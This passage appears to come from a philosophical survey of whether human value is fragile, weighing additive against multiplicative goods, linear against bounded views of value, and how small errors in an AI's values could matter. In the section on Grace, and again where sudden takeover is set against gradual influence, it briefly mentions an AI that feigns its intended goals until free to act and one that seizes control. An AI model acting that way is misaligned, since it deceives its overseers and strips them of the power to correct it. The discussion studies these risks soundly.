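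Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that a move of this sort is nearly always available. He uses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. He gives a virtuous, happy life the value 6, a virtuous, unhappy one 4, a vicious, unhappy one 2 and a vicious, happy one 0. Happiness adds 2 to a virtuous life and takes 2 away from a vicious one, so no fixed value for happiness could produce these numbers.

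Yet Brown gives a method for finding other parts whose values add up. Each part is a fact that rules out one of the four kinds of life. Not being both virtuous and happy is worth −2, not being both virtuous and unhappy is worth 0, not being both vicious and unhappy is worth 2, and not being both vicious and happy is worth 4. The last three facts are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values sum to 6. These facts are strange things to call goods, and none of them could exist without one of the more specific lives that make it true. Brown concludes that additivity is a significant claim only where at least some parts could exist on their own, as half of a painting could.

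Even if the values of different goods add up, leaving out one good can remove all the value. Suppose someone adds up the values of seeing beautiful things, understanding the world, enjoying a friend's company and laughing at jokes. If each of these includes being conscious, an AI that leaves out consciousness removes them all, and the sum is zero. The size of the loss depends on how many of the goods depend on the missing one, whether or not the theory is additive.

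Taking logarithms turns a product of goods into a sum, and the two rank guaranteed futures in the same order. But they can rank gambles differently, which matters if the scale of value is defined by lotteries. Suppose a coin toss decides between a future worth 1 and one worth 0.01. Someone who averages the values considers the toss as good as a guaranteed future worth 0.505, while someone who averages their logarithms considers it only as good as a guaranteed future worth 0.1.

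### The additive fallacy

In *The additive fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan names a mistake that bears directly on thought experiments about missing values. He criticizes what he calls contrast arguments, which compare two cases that differ in just one factor. Brown describes the best-known example, from the philosopher James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by while he dies. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels infers that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. Kagan objects that this inference assumes a factor contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

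It is easy to make the same mistake with Yudkowsky's imagined minds. The mind without boredom shows, at most, how much boredom matters when almost every other human value is present, so we can't calculate the loss from two omissions by adding the loss from each. For example, if an AI's creatures have no experiences, it makes little further difference whether they also lack novelty. The other side can make the mistake just as easily. A painting may be worth nothing in a universe without viewers, but it doesn't follow that an AI could leave paintings out of a universe full of viewers without losing any value.

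To test whether a good adds or multiplies, we can compare the loss from removing it in a future that is rich in everything else with the loss in one that is poor in everything else. The good adds if the two losses are equal, and multiplies if a future ten times richer loses ten times as much. Music doesn't multiply, because although any civilization would lose something without it, one with a hundred other pleasures would lose no more than one with ten, and might well lose less. Consciousness, on the usual view, does multiply, because removing it would take away everything of value in either civilization.

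### Enjoyment of something worthwhile

Hybrid theories of wellbeing multiply goods within a single life. Derek Parfit suggested one at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to settle the dispute between people who value only pleasure and people who also value things such as knowledge and love. He thought each side might be half right. On this view, what is good for someone is to enjoy or want things that are worth enjoying, and neither the enjoyment or desire nor its object has any value alone.

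In its strict form, this view makes wellbeing something like enjoyment multiplied by the worth of what one enjoys. Life in the experience machine then scores 1 × 0 = 0, and a great discovery that its discoverer doesn't enjoy scores 0 × 1 = 0. An AI that provided any amount of one without the other would create no wellbeing.

Small children and animals are a problem for the strict form. A baby laughing in the bath is not doing anything very significant, but the bath still seems good for her. A defender might reply that splashing about is worthwhile enough to count, but then it is harder to exclude the pleasures of the machine. Joyless achievement is also a problem. A miserable doctor who cures a disease seems to have gained something from her life's work, though a hybrid theorist could say that it was good for her patients and not for her.

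In a looser hybrid, enjoyment (*E*) and the worth of its object (*O*) each count for something alone and for more together. Suppose wellbeing is 0.2 × *E* + 0.1 × *O* + 0.7 × *E* × *O*, where *E* and *O* range from 0 to 1 and the weights are invented. A life with both at 1 then has a wellbeing of 1, empty bliss has 0.2 and joyless achievement has 0.1. An AI that didn't care whether experiences were about anything real would lose 80% of the value in each life, which would be terrible but still much better than extinction.

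Moorhouse and MacAskill say that someone who thinks wellbeing consists of a list of goods might regard a future full of blissful "happiness machines" as losing almost everything of value. That conclusion requires a further assumption, either that pleasure has a tiny weight or that it counts for little without the other goods. If pleasure is instead one of five equally weighted goods that add up, the future with happiness machines keeps a fifth of the value.

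Suffering doesn't seem to follow the hybrid pattern. Agony is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not it is about anything real, so even people who think goods multiply have reason to add up pains separately.

### Does anything matter without experience?

The usual argument that consciousness is a condition of all welfare starts from the idea that welfare is what is good *for* someone. Rust can ruin a car, but nobody would protect the car for its own sake, because it has no point of view from which things could go well or badly. Now imagine a being that talks, makes plans and keeps its promises to friends exactly as a person would, but has no experiences. If it is like the car in this respect, then its projects and friendships do it no good, and consciousness is something all the other goods require rather than one more good to add to them.

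Opponents who think that welfare consists in getting what one wants can resist this. Wanting might just be representing a goal and acting to bring it about, which something could perhaps do without experience. Its life would then go well when it got what it wanted. These opponents can also point out that people seem to be harmed by things they never notice, such as a secret betrayal. If a harm doesn't have to enter the victim's experience, they can ask why the victim must have any experience at all.

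The example of betrayal doesn't show that a being without consciousness can have a welfare, since the betrayed person is conscious even if she never learns of the betrayal. Consciousness may be necessary for having a welfare without every part of that welfare being conscious. Opponents of the consciousness requirement also have to explain which unconscious goals count. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, and hardly anyone thinks that opening a window harms it. Opponents can require beliefs, long-term plans or the ability to reconsider a goal, but they must then explain why these matter if nobody is there to feel anything.

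Others accept that welfare requires consciousness but deny that all value is welfare. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He later suggested instead, in *Ethics* (1912), that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness. On his earlier view, an AI that filled space with unseen beauty would have made something of value, but he never thought unseen beauty was worth much compared with somebody's enjoyment of beauty.

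A future can have partial value even if consciousness acts as a multiplier within each life, so that a life without it is worth nothing. Suppose an AI that is indifferent to consciousness builds many kinds of minds, and 30% of the minds happen to be conscious and live as well as anyone could. If the value of the future is the sum of the value of its lives, this future has 30% of the value it would have had if all the minds had been conscious and lived that well. But if the AI copies the most efficient design everywhere, either all the minds are conscious or none are, and the future could have no value.

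### Which missing values multiply

Consciousness is the strongest candidate for a multiplier. On most views, welfare requires it, and even people who see some value in unseen beauty usually consider that value a small addition. The next strongest candidate is pleasantness of experience. Hedonists think the value of everything else depends on it, and strict hybrid theorists agree that goods are worth nothing without enjoyment, though ordinary objective list theorists would count happiness as one large good to be added to the others.

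The many particular things that people enjoy, such as music, jokes, sport, gardening and romance, are at the other end. For these we have evidence from actual lives as well as from imagined galaxies. Plenty of people have no ear for music or no interest in romance and still live very well, partly because they find other things to enjoy. If an AI's goals left out one of these things, the loss would probably be no more than its share of the total value, and less if people could spend the time on something else. The goals could leave out several before the loss became severe. The evidence is weaker for a whole civilization than for one person, since someone who doesn't enjoy music still lives among people who do.

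Real reference lies somewhere in between, because on the looser hybrid, it makes enjoyment more valuable, but enjoyment has some value without it. Self-direction is probably similar. A person who never makes a real choice may still enjoy her friends and her work, but they no longer express anything about her, so their value falls along with her freedom. A single breach of consent is more like a subtraction, because it need not spoil what happens afterwards.

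Variety is the hardest good to classify as adding or multiplying, because its role depends on how much value a repeat has. If an exact repeat adds nothing, variety determines how many of the AI's afternoons count, so it acts as a multiplier. If repeats keep their full value, variety only adds to the total, possibly by a small amount.

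## How the size of the future changes the answer

Suppose an AI has every human value except the wish to see life spread beyond the solar system. It builds the common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy, free people, and goes no further. Most people alive today would not notice anything missing. Neither would the hundred billion, since settling another star would not improve their own lives. Yet some moral views imply that this AI has achieved almost none of the value it could have, while others imply that it has achieved most of it. These views disagree about how value grows with the matter, energy, space and time a civilization uses.

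Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best feasible one by its standards, and fussy if few do. They consider futures in which humanity survives but nobody tries much harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcome. If fewer than about 1% of those futures are worth more than half as much as the best, the view is fussy. Someone who thinks abundance and personal freedom are roughly enough has an easygoing view, and would put the common-sense utopia above half the value of the best feasible future.

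An AI that shares most human values fits this test badly, because it does try hard to reach something close to the best outcome. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill grants that someone could hold a fussy view and still expect people in the future to aim at the narrow target and hit it. A fussy view implies that the target is small, but it doesn't settle how far a missing value would push the AI's aim off it.

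### Value in proportion to resources

On a linear view, a civilization that uses twice the resources equally well creates twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Each region of space and time contributes value independently of the others, so the total value is the sum of these contributions.

To be worth more than half as much as the best feasible future, a future then has to use most of the resources within reach, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They count about 10²² stars in those galaxies, so a future confined to one star would achieve about 10⁻²² of that value, even if it used the star as well as possible.

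Their table scores the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, but that figure is only a stand-in for some tiny positive number. They point out that, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. That gamble is worth about 0.00001, so it would be worse than the utopia if the utopia really scored 0.0001.

These fractions assume that a best feasible future fills nearly all the galaxies. But a future only has to match the 99.99th percentile to count as best feasible, so an ideal Milky Way would score 1 if fewer than one future in ten thousand did better. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that settling other stars is feasible and even likely, but settling them and also using them well might be much rarer. OscarD, a commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, has the opposite worry that, on an extreme enough view,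 most of the value might lie in the top hundredth of a percent of futures. Some futures would then score far above 1.

The second condition is that the civilization uses its resources for something close to the best purpose. If the value of each region is counted separately, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

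This changes how a linear hedonist judges the repeated afternoon. She doesn't mind the repetition, but she objects that the AI looked for the best afternoon rather than the most happiness per unit of computing power. Suppose a simpler mind could feel a tenth as much joy using a thousandth of the computing power. Filling the same computers with simpler minds would produce a hundred times as much joy, so the repeated afternoon would score at most 0.01. On this view, the loss comes entirely from ignoring how much computing power the joy requires, not from the AI's lack of boredom.

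### Are most uses far worse than the best?

The second condition is demanding only if the best use of resources is much better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is, because they expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution like that of wealth, in which a few cases are enormously larger than the typical one.

If a million possible designs for a civilization require the same resources and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half of them are at least half as good as the best. If instead doubling the value always halves the number of designs that reach it, as is roughly true of the sizes of large cities, the best design is worth about a million times as much as the worst, and only one other is likely to be even half as good. A design that barely makes the top 1% has about one ten-thousandth of the value of the best. An AI with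 mostly human values would not choose at random, but on these assumptions it could choose a design better than 99% of the alternatives and still lose almost all of the possible value.

Part of the support for fat tails comes from analogy with wealth, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations, which all have them. The effects of different global health programmes apparently do too, and they are a closer comparison because they are measured as good done per unit of cost. But these fat tails all have particular causes, such as books selling well because they are already bestsellers, and there need not be a similar cause for fat tails in the value of different ways of arranging a galaxy.

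Moorhouse and MacAskill also appeal to intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. They also cite Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), who asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half said the stronger one was at least twice as intense as the other. If intensities follow the same kind of rule as city sizes, half the respondents should report a ratio above two, so the answers fit a distribution with a very fat tail. However, people may be bad at putting ratios on remembered feelings, and a more intense experience is not always a better one. The answers also come from human brains, which nobody designed to produce joy efficiently.

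Their last argument is that uncertainty alone is enough to give a forecast a fat tail. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the distribution has a fat tail, that possibility accounts for nearly all of the probability she gives to sufficiently high values, so her overall forecast has a fat tail too. But she still thinks it 90% likely that decent uses of resources achieve a fair share of what is possible. The argument gives her a reason to care about the best uses, but much less reason to expect that an AI that missed them would lose most of the achievable value.

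### A ceiling on value

Many people find linear views fanatical because they favour a gamble at long odds over a guaranteed utopia. The usual alternative is a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling as goods accumulate. Whether a bounded view is easygoing depends on what the ceiling applies to.

If the ceiling on value applies to the whole universe, it changes very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations. Humanity could then add only a tiny amount to the total, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose the value of the universe is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the total amount of goods, and humanity could add at most a millionth of a unit. If it used half its resources, it would achieve 50.00001% of the value it could have added. For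 practical purposes, the view is linear, and just as fussy as other linear views. But this argument depends on there being other civilizations. If Earth's is the only one there will ever be, a ceiling on the universe's value also limits how much value humanity can add.

The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If it is low enough, an ordinary good future can get near it. For example, if *x* times the goods in one common-sense utopia have a value of 1 − 0.2^*x*, then one utopia has 80% of the maximum value, two have 96% and five have 99.97%.

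On such a view, quantity can make up for poor quality. Suppose an AI doesn't care whether its people's discoveries and friendships are real, and this removes 90% of the good in each star system it settles. A future with one system contains 0.1 units of good and is worth only 0.15. A future with a hundred systems contains ten units and is worth more than 0.9999. On a linear view, adding systems doesn't compensate for the loss, because a civilization that used the same systems properly would always be ten times better. Adding systems also doesn't help if the AI fills them with beings that feel nothing and this makes each system worthless, because the total good is still zero.

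Limiting the ceiling to humanity's own contribution has an awkward consequence. Suppose option B gives at least as good a chance as option A of reaching any given level of total value in the universe. Then it seems A cannot be better. But someone who cares only about the difference humanity makes may still prefer A, because it ties good outcomes more closely to what humanity does.

### Counting bads separately

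The bounded calculations so far have included only goods, but a future may also contain suffering. Joint counting subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the remainder. Separate counting applies a curve to each and adds the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad. With the curve above, and the same curve turned upside down for bads, both methods value the second future at 0.9997. Under joint counting, the first future scores slightly higher, because nine units of good remain after the subtraction. Under separate counting, it scores almost 1 for its goods minus 0.8 for its bads, or about 0.2.

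Under the second method, even a view with a low upper limit on value can be very fussy. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilization that has spread to all 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, for bads. If a star system full of good things is enough to get at least halfway to the upper limit, then one full of equally bad things is enough to get at least halfway to the lower limit. The goods cannot compensate, because they are already close to their upper limit, so the future is worth no more than half as much as the best possible future.

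An AI with a small, constant fault would therefore do more harm by succeeding on a larger scale. Suppose it produces one unit of bad for every thousand units of good. If we count good and bad separately and use the same curve, its future is worth 0.80 when it has produced one unit of good, 0.99 at five units, 0.85 at a hundred and 0.20 at a thousand. Beyond that, the value falls towards zero.

Joint counting avoids this but has a strange result of its own. If a million galaxies of bads are balanced exactly by enough galaxies of goods, the total is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then raises the value from that of extinction to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much. OscarD suggests multiplying people's average welfare by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. One more happy star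 system would hardly change the average, so the jump would disappear. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind, and that it must still exclude value outside humanity's reach to avoid becoming linear in practice. He adds that it would probably make an early extinction look attractive, because nothing limits how bad the worst futures can be.

OscarD thinks counting goods and bads separately is implausible, since it is unclear whether we should classify moments, lives or galaxies as good or bad. A happy life that includes a week of toothache contains no bads if we count whole lives, but it contains some if we count moments, and a galaxy of such lives would contain a huge number.

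### The same flaws on different views

The table gives scores for four AIs, using the curve above for the two views with a low ceiling. The scores assume that a common-sense utopia is the best possible use of a star system, which favors the linear view.

| What the AI does | Linear view | Low ceiling, joint counting | Low ceiling, separate counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds one perfect star system and stops | 10⁻²² | 0.80 | 0.80 |
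| Fills every system, with half the possible good in each | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fills every system, but uses a thousandth of its resources for bads | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fills every system with beings that have no experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first AI lacks ambition, which is a disaster only on a linear view. The third might lack concern for one kind of mind, such as the digital workers that keep its cities running. The future it creates is close to perfect on a linear view, but no better than extinction if we count bads separately. So people who agree about which value is missing can still disagree about how much its absence matters. Only the last AI, which leaves out something that every other good depends on, fails on every view.

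If value per unit of resources has a fat tail, the second AI's score of 0.50 is too high. Achieving half the possible good in each system would then be remarkable, and an AI with a distorted concept of wellbeing might achieve a thousandth of it. With a low ceiling on value, the error would make almost no difference, because 10²² systems at a thousandth each would still be worth almost exactly 1.

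### A ceiling for each kind of experience

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have since proposed a different kind of ceiling in *The Saturation View* (2026), which is directly relevant to an AI without boredom. On their view, the value of an experience depends on how good it is and on how many similar experiences exist. Near-duplicates add less and less, and their combined value approaches a limit. Total value is also limited, because there are only so many kinds of experience.

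Part of the motivation is that many theories of population ethics recommend a monoculture. *The Saturation View* argues that, on those theories, no use of a fixed stock of resources is better than copying a small number of beings over and over. The repeated afternoon is an example of such a future. Suppose there are a million equally good kinds of afternoon, each with the same limit on the value it can add. The AI's endless replay would reach the limit for only one kind, so it would achieve about a millionth of the best possible value, however many galaxies it filled. An AI that valued variety but stayed in the Milky Way might do far better, though it would do far worse on a linear view.

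MacAskill acknowledges that the importance of variety is an old idea and points to Yudkowsky as an earlier source. A critical reply, *The Reified Referent*, accepts that variety can be useful as a means, for example in exploration. But its author cares more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness, and fears that pursuing variety would widen the range of good and bad feelings at the expense of tranquillity.

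The verdict changes again on a critical-level view of populations, where a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. If each run of the afternoon creates a new mind that lasts a few hours, each life might contain 10 units of wellbeing. With a threshold of 100, each would count as −90, so billions of delightful afternoons would make the world worse. If one continuous mind instead lives through all the afternoons, forgetting each in turn, the same hours form one very long life whose total wellbeing is far above the threshold.

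### Someone unsure which view is right

Suppose someone is undecided between a linear and a bounded view, and averages their scores after setting the best feasible future to 1 on each. This treats the stakes as equal on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the history of astronomy to show why that is a problem. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to find that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better, so a common-sense utopia became a correspondingly smaller fraction of it. Someone who kept setting the best future to 1 would have had to cut the linear view's influence on ordinary choices by the same factor, just because there turned out to be more to gain.

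Moorhouse and MacAskill test several methods of comparing moral views on a choice between two plans. The cautious plan gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If all the views are assumed to agree on the gap in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious plan is easily the better one, and the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. If the views are put on a common scale by how widely their values vary across possible futures, the two plans are nearly equal. Under a third method, which compares the views in pairs using outcomes they seem to value equally, the ambitious plan is much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about the plans, but they think that on the better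 methods the linear view should carry more weight than the bounded ones when every option is better than extinction.

The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, questions how much attention very fragile futures deserve. If a future is on course for 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of the best one, even a tenfold improvement only brings it to 10⁻⁹. Protecting a future that is on course for the best outcome gains far more, so he would concentrate on cases where value is not fragile. MacAskill agrees if the reason for optimism is that future beings will come to want the right things, but disagrees if it is that value has a low ceiling, because reaching the best future may be a much smaller achievement on a bounded view of value than on a linear one.

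### A small share of something vast

The common-sense utopia scores only 10⁻²², yet it has more than ten times as many people as the world today. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that many of the futures that score badly would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Nobody would call the present world with all its misery removed worthless, but it would score even lower.

If we instead count one happy human life as 1, a generation of the common-sense utopia is worth a hundred billion on a linear view, however many galaxies lie out of reach. But changing the unit doesn't change any choices. Someone with a linear view would still have to give up the utopia for a tiny chance of the galaxies, so anyone who finds that absurd has to reject the view, not just the unit. The size of the universe supports the claim that an AI without ambition would forgo almost all the possible value, but not Yudkowsky's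 claim about an AI without boredom, which would be just as strong if the Milky Way were all there was.

Another objection is that some moral views don't fit on the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that any two prospects can be ranked, which they call a very substantive assumption that needs more work. Someone who cannot rank a small, kind civilization against a huge, brilliant one cannot score an AI that builds the first instead of the second, so her view is neither fussy nor easygoing. Others deny that one future can be better than another independently of anyone's point of view. They can still object that the AI wronged someone or broke a promise, but not that it achieved only one 20-billionth of the possible good.

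Someone who accepts a linear view might agree that a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the galaxies is worth more than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, but still think it wrong to stake a hundred billion lives on that chance.

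## How different is "slightly different"?

Most of the AIs described so far lack a whole value, such as boredom or any wish to settle other stars. An AI that learned its values from human examples might instead have every human value and get each one slightly wrong. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* notes that Yudkowsky's general claim covers any future that doesn't reliably inherit human values, so the claim applies to this AI too. People who argue about small errors often disagree about what makes an error small.

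### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Yudkowsky's argument to the claim that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. Systems that learn from large numbers of photographs don't make that kind of mistake. Grace shows eight computer-generated faces, not picked for quality, and recalls one blatant failure among those she had seen, a face made of neon green goo. She suspects that people in 2009 expected to write down an AI's values, and that they kept the conclusion after machine learning had changed the method. In her view, Yudkowsky's cases show that value is lost when one of its components is missing entirely, which implies little about smaller errors.

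The usual reply is that producing a typical face is different from producing whatever scores highest as a face. A face generator usually produces pictures similar to those in its training data. A maximizer would search all possible pictures for the one that scores highest by its learned standard, and such searches on image classifiers have often produced meaningless patterns. Likewise, an AI trained on descriptions of good lives might describe a typical good life perfectly but choose something horrible when it searched for the highest-scoring life.

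Training examples alone cannot rule this out. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that any practical set of labelled pictures fits a vast number of concepts that disagree about other pictures. There are only 512 black-and-white pictures made of nine squares, but someone who has labelled a hundred of them as examples or non-examples of a concept still has about 10¹²⁴ ways to label the rest. But learning systems favour regular patterns, which is why a face generator can draw people who don't exist. Good faces are evidence that the learned pattern matches the human concept near the examples, but Grace's critics worry about what happens far from them.

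### A region instead of a point

In a separate argument, Grace treats human values as a region rather than a single point, because humans would probably still differ somewhat in their values after any amount of reflection. Even one person might end up in different parts of the region, depending on accidents of how she reflected. Grace argues that if an AI's values fall inside the region, letting them determine the future is no worse on average than letting some other human's values do so. An AI with values just outside the region might still behave acceptably if laws and incentives made it worthwhile, as they do for many people with unpleasant goals. Grace expects this to work less well for very capable AIs.

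Grace uses *d* for the distance between an AI's goals and the human goals its designers wanted it to have, and asks whether *d* is small enough, not whether it is zero. Training on a limited number of examples leaves some error, which more data reduces. Worse, training might produce a system that pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act, in which case *d* could be almost anything. Grace thinks *d* is plausibly very small if nobody creates such a system by accident. She doesn't know how to describe a disaster that results from a truly slight difference, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy.

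In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that the objections disappear if the argument for risk is changed slightly. They also think that current techniques for giving AIs the right goals are probably too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who expects the errors in AIs' goals to be large could agree with them about the techniques and with Grace about small errors.

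Human values also vary more in some ways than in others, just as adults differ far more in height than in where their noses sit on their faces. People disagree a great deal about how much fairness matters compared with prosperity, but hardly at all about whether it matters that somebody is there to experience the future. An AI's values might be as close to a typical human's as most other people's are, but differ in a way that human values don't. Grace's argument gives no reassurance about such an AI.

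### Mutating a definition of happiness

Yudkowsky has also discussed errors that don't leave out a whole value, in a passage the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Suppose someone has an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it. Yudkowsky says that the value an AI would create by following the mutated version "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument he has seen for this is extremal Goodhart, the tendency of a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases to stop tracking it in extreme ones. He doesn't think this argument proves that a utility function has to be exactly right.

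Bytes are an odd unit for measuring errors in values, because changes of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose the specification stores the weight of one good as 0.5 in the standard 64-bit format. Flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 10⁻¹⁶, which is harmless. Flipping the second bit raises it to roughly 9 × 10³⁰⁷, which makes every other good irrelevant.

Random edits to a finished specification might well reduce its value rapidly, as they would the performance of most computer programs. But training repeatedly adjusts a system to do better on examples, so an absurdly large weight would soon show up in the system's behaviour and training would reduce it. The errors that remain are more likely to be ones that make little difference to performance on the examples. Those errors might still be serious in unfamiliar situations, but we can't infer how serious from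 Yudkowsky's claim about mutations.

### Which errors, and what happens next?

Fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so to say whether value is fragile, we have to specify a perturbation (the change made to the AI's values) and a process by which those values affect the world. Adding errors to an AI's training data is a different perturbation from editing its utility function. The process might be a single maximizer taking over the world, an AI that optimizes only mildly, or a society in which many people and AIs keep one another in check.

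Suppose human values give equal weight to twenty goods, 5 points each out of 100. One AI drops a good, which changes the weights by 5 points. Another gives ten of the goods 5.25 points and the other ten 4.75, which also changes the weights by 5 points in total. Each AI then divides the same resources among the goods in the way it considers best. Let the best possible future be worth 1. If the value of the future is the geometric mean of the amounts of the twenty goods, the first AI creates a future worth 0, because it spends nothing on one good, and the second creates one worth 0.999. If the goods instead have an elasticity of substitution of 2, the two futures are worth 0.95 and 0.998.

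The errors are equal in size only if we add up the changes in the weights. If we compare the largest change in any one weight, the omission is twenty times bigger. Some participants therefore prefer to ask which measures of distance imply that value is fragile. A useful measure would count two sets of values as close only if the best futures according to one were also very good according to the other.

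Measuring the difference by the AI's largest error about any possible future does guarantee a limit on the loss. If the AI's score for every future is within 0.02 of that future's true value, it loses at most 0.04, however hard it searches. This is because it scores the best available future at most 0.02 too low, and the future it chooses must score at least as high and be worth at most 0.02 less than its score. An AI can therefore cause ruin only if it is badly wrong about at least one future it could bring about. The AI that dropped a good is wrong in this way, since it gives a top score to a future that is worth nothing under the geometric mean.

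However, nobody can check the score an AI would give to every possible future. A test on a million ordinary situations might never find an error larger than 0.02, but the AI could still be wrong by 0.9 about a kind of civilization that no one thought to include.

The direction of an error matters too. Near the best future, value behaves roughly like height near the top of a hill, so the loss from a small step is about half the curvature times the square of the distance. A step of 0.1 reduces value by 0.01 in a direction where the curvature is 2, but by 0.5 where it is 100. An AI that is slightly wrong about how much music there should be might step in a gentle direction, while one that is slightly wrong about which computations are conscious might step in a steep one. If something prevents the AI from changing the world in the steep directions, little value is lost. But this approximation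 holds only near the best future, and a powerful AI might move the world far from there.

An AI's sense of similarity may also differ from ours. Two futures might look almost identical in the AI's internal representation but completely different to a human. Optimists answer that simple hand-written rules for recognizing objects would also be very fragile, yet machine learning recognizes objects well, so it could learn a human sense of similarity too. Pessimists reply that a system can predict the world accurately without using the same concepts as people, and that nobody knows how to check whether the concepts match.

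The optimists are predicting what will probably happen, while the pessimists want to know what anyone can verify, so they are partly answering different questions. An engineer would not build the world's longest bridge just because a standard design had always worked for shorter ones, but her refusal doesn't show that the bridge would fall.

How an AI acts and gains influence can matter as much as how far its values are from ours. If an AI asks permission before doing anything drastic, people can correct its mistakes about their values once they notice them. If AIs gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than that influence grows. Companies, politicians and other people already have goals that differ from those of humanity as a whole, and laws and social pressure limit the damage, though not always well. Two people could therefore agree on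 exactly how an AI's values differ from ours and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a sudden takeover and the other expects years of adjustment.

### Other people's ideal futures

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what the fragility of value implies about other humans. The argument from extreme optimization applies to humans as well as AIs, and it gives no minimum size below which a difference in values stops mattering. Humans' values differ from one another, so if slight differences ruin everything, a person should expect nearly every other human's ideal future to be almost worthless to her too.

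Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with blissful lives in experience machines. Yudkowsky treats these values as ruinous, so if the friends still held them after reflection, they would be as bad as paperclip maximizers by his standards. The same problem might arise between people whose views are much closer. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who all want to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but who settle on slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure. If a slightly different form of happiness is nearly worthless, each of them should regard the others' hedonium as little better than paperclips.

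People who cooperate today might also want very different things if they had enough power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With much more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing about the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss.

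Carlsmith extends the reasoning to changes within one person. Her values may shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so she might have to distrust her own future self. The only safe ruler of the universe would then be her present self. Carlsmith says that this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he doesn't recommend it himself.

A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* objects that ordinary population growth would then be bad for everyone already alive, because it adds people with different values and reduces each person's share of power. He doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. His comparison is a good reason not to treat everyone with different values as a threat. But most people live among others who can resist them, trade with them or take them to court, so population growth is weak evidence about what any of them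 would do with complete control.

### Three ways out

A believer in fragility could say that humans are similar enough to one another to be safe. They have similar bodies, genes and brains, and much of their upbringing is alike, while an AI has few of these similarities to humans. Carlsmith agrees that the similarities are important but says nobody has shown that they are enough. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often have similar brains and habits of thought to classical utilitarians. Yet classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss if they could optimize it, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

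Another possibility is that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky, for example, might eventually agree about boredom and real reference. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. It also raises the question of why an AI trained on human examples couldn't reach the same conclusions by reflecting.

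The remaining option is to accept that most humans' ideal futures would be nearly worthless to other humans. This is consistent, but it makes the fragility of value much less useful as an argument about AI, since it would apply equally to a human dictator. The claim is also hard to believe. Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, and although he dislikes experience machines, he thinks a universe full of them would be worth sacrificing a lot for if the alternative were paperclips.

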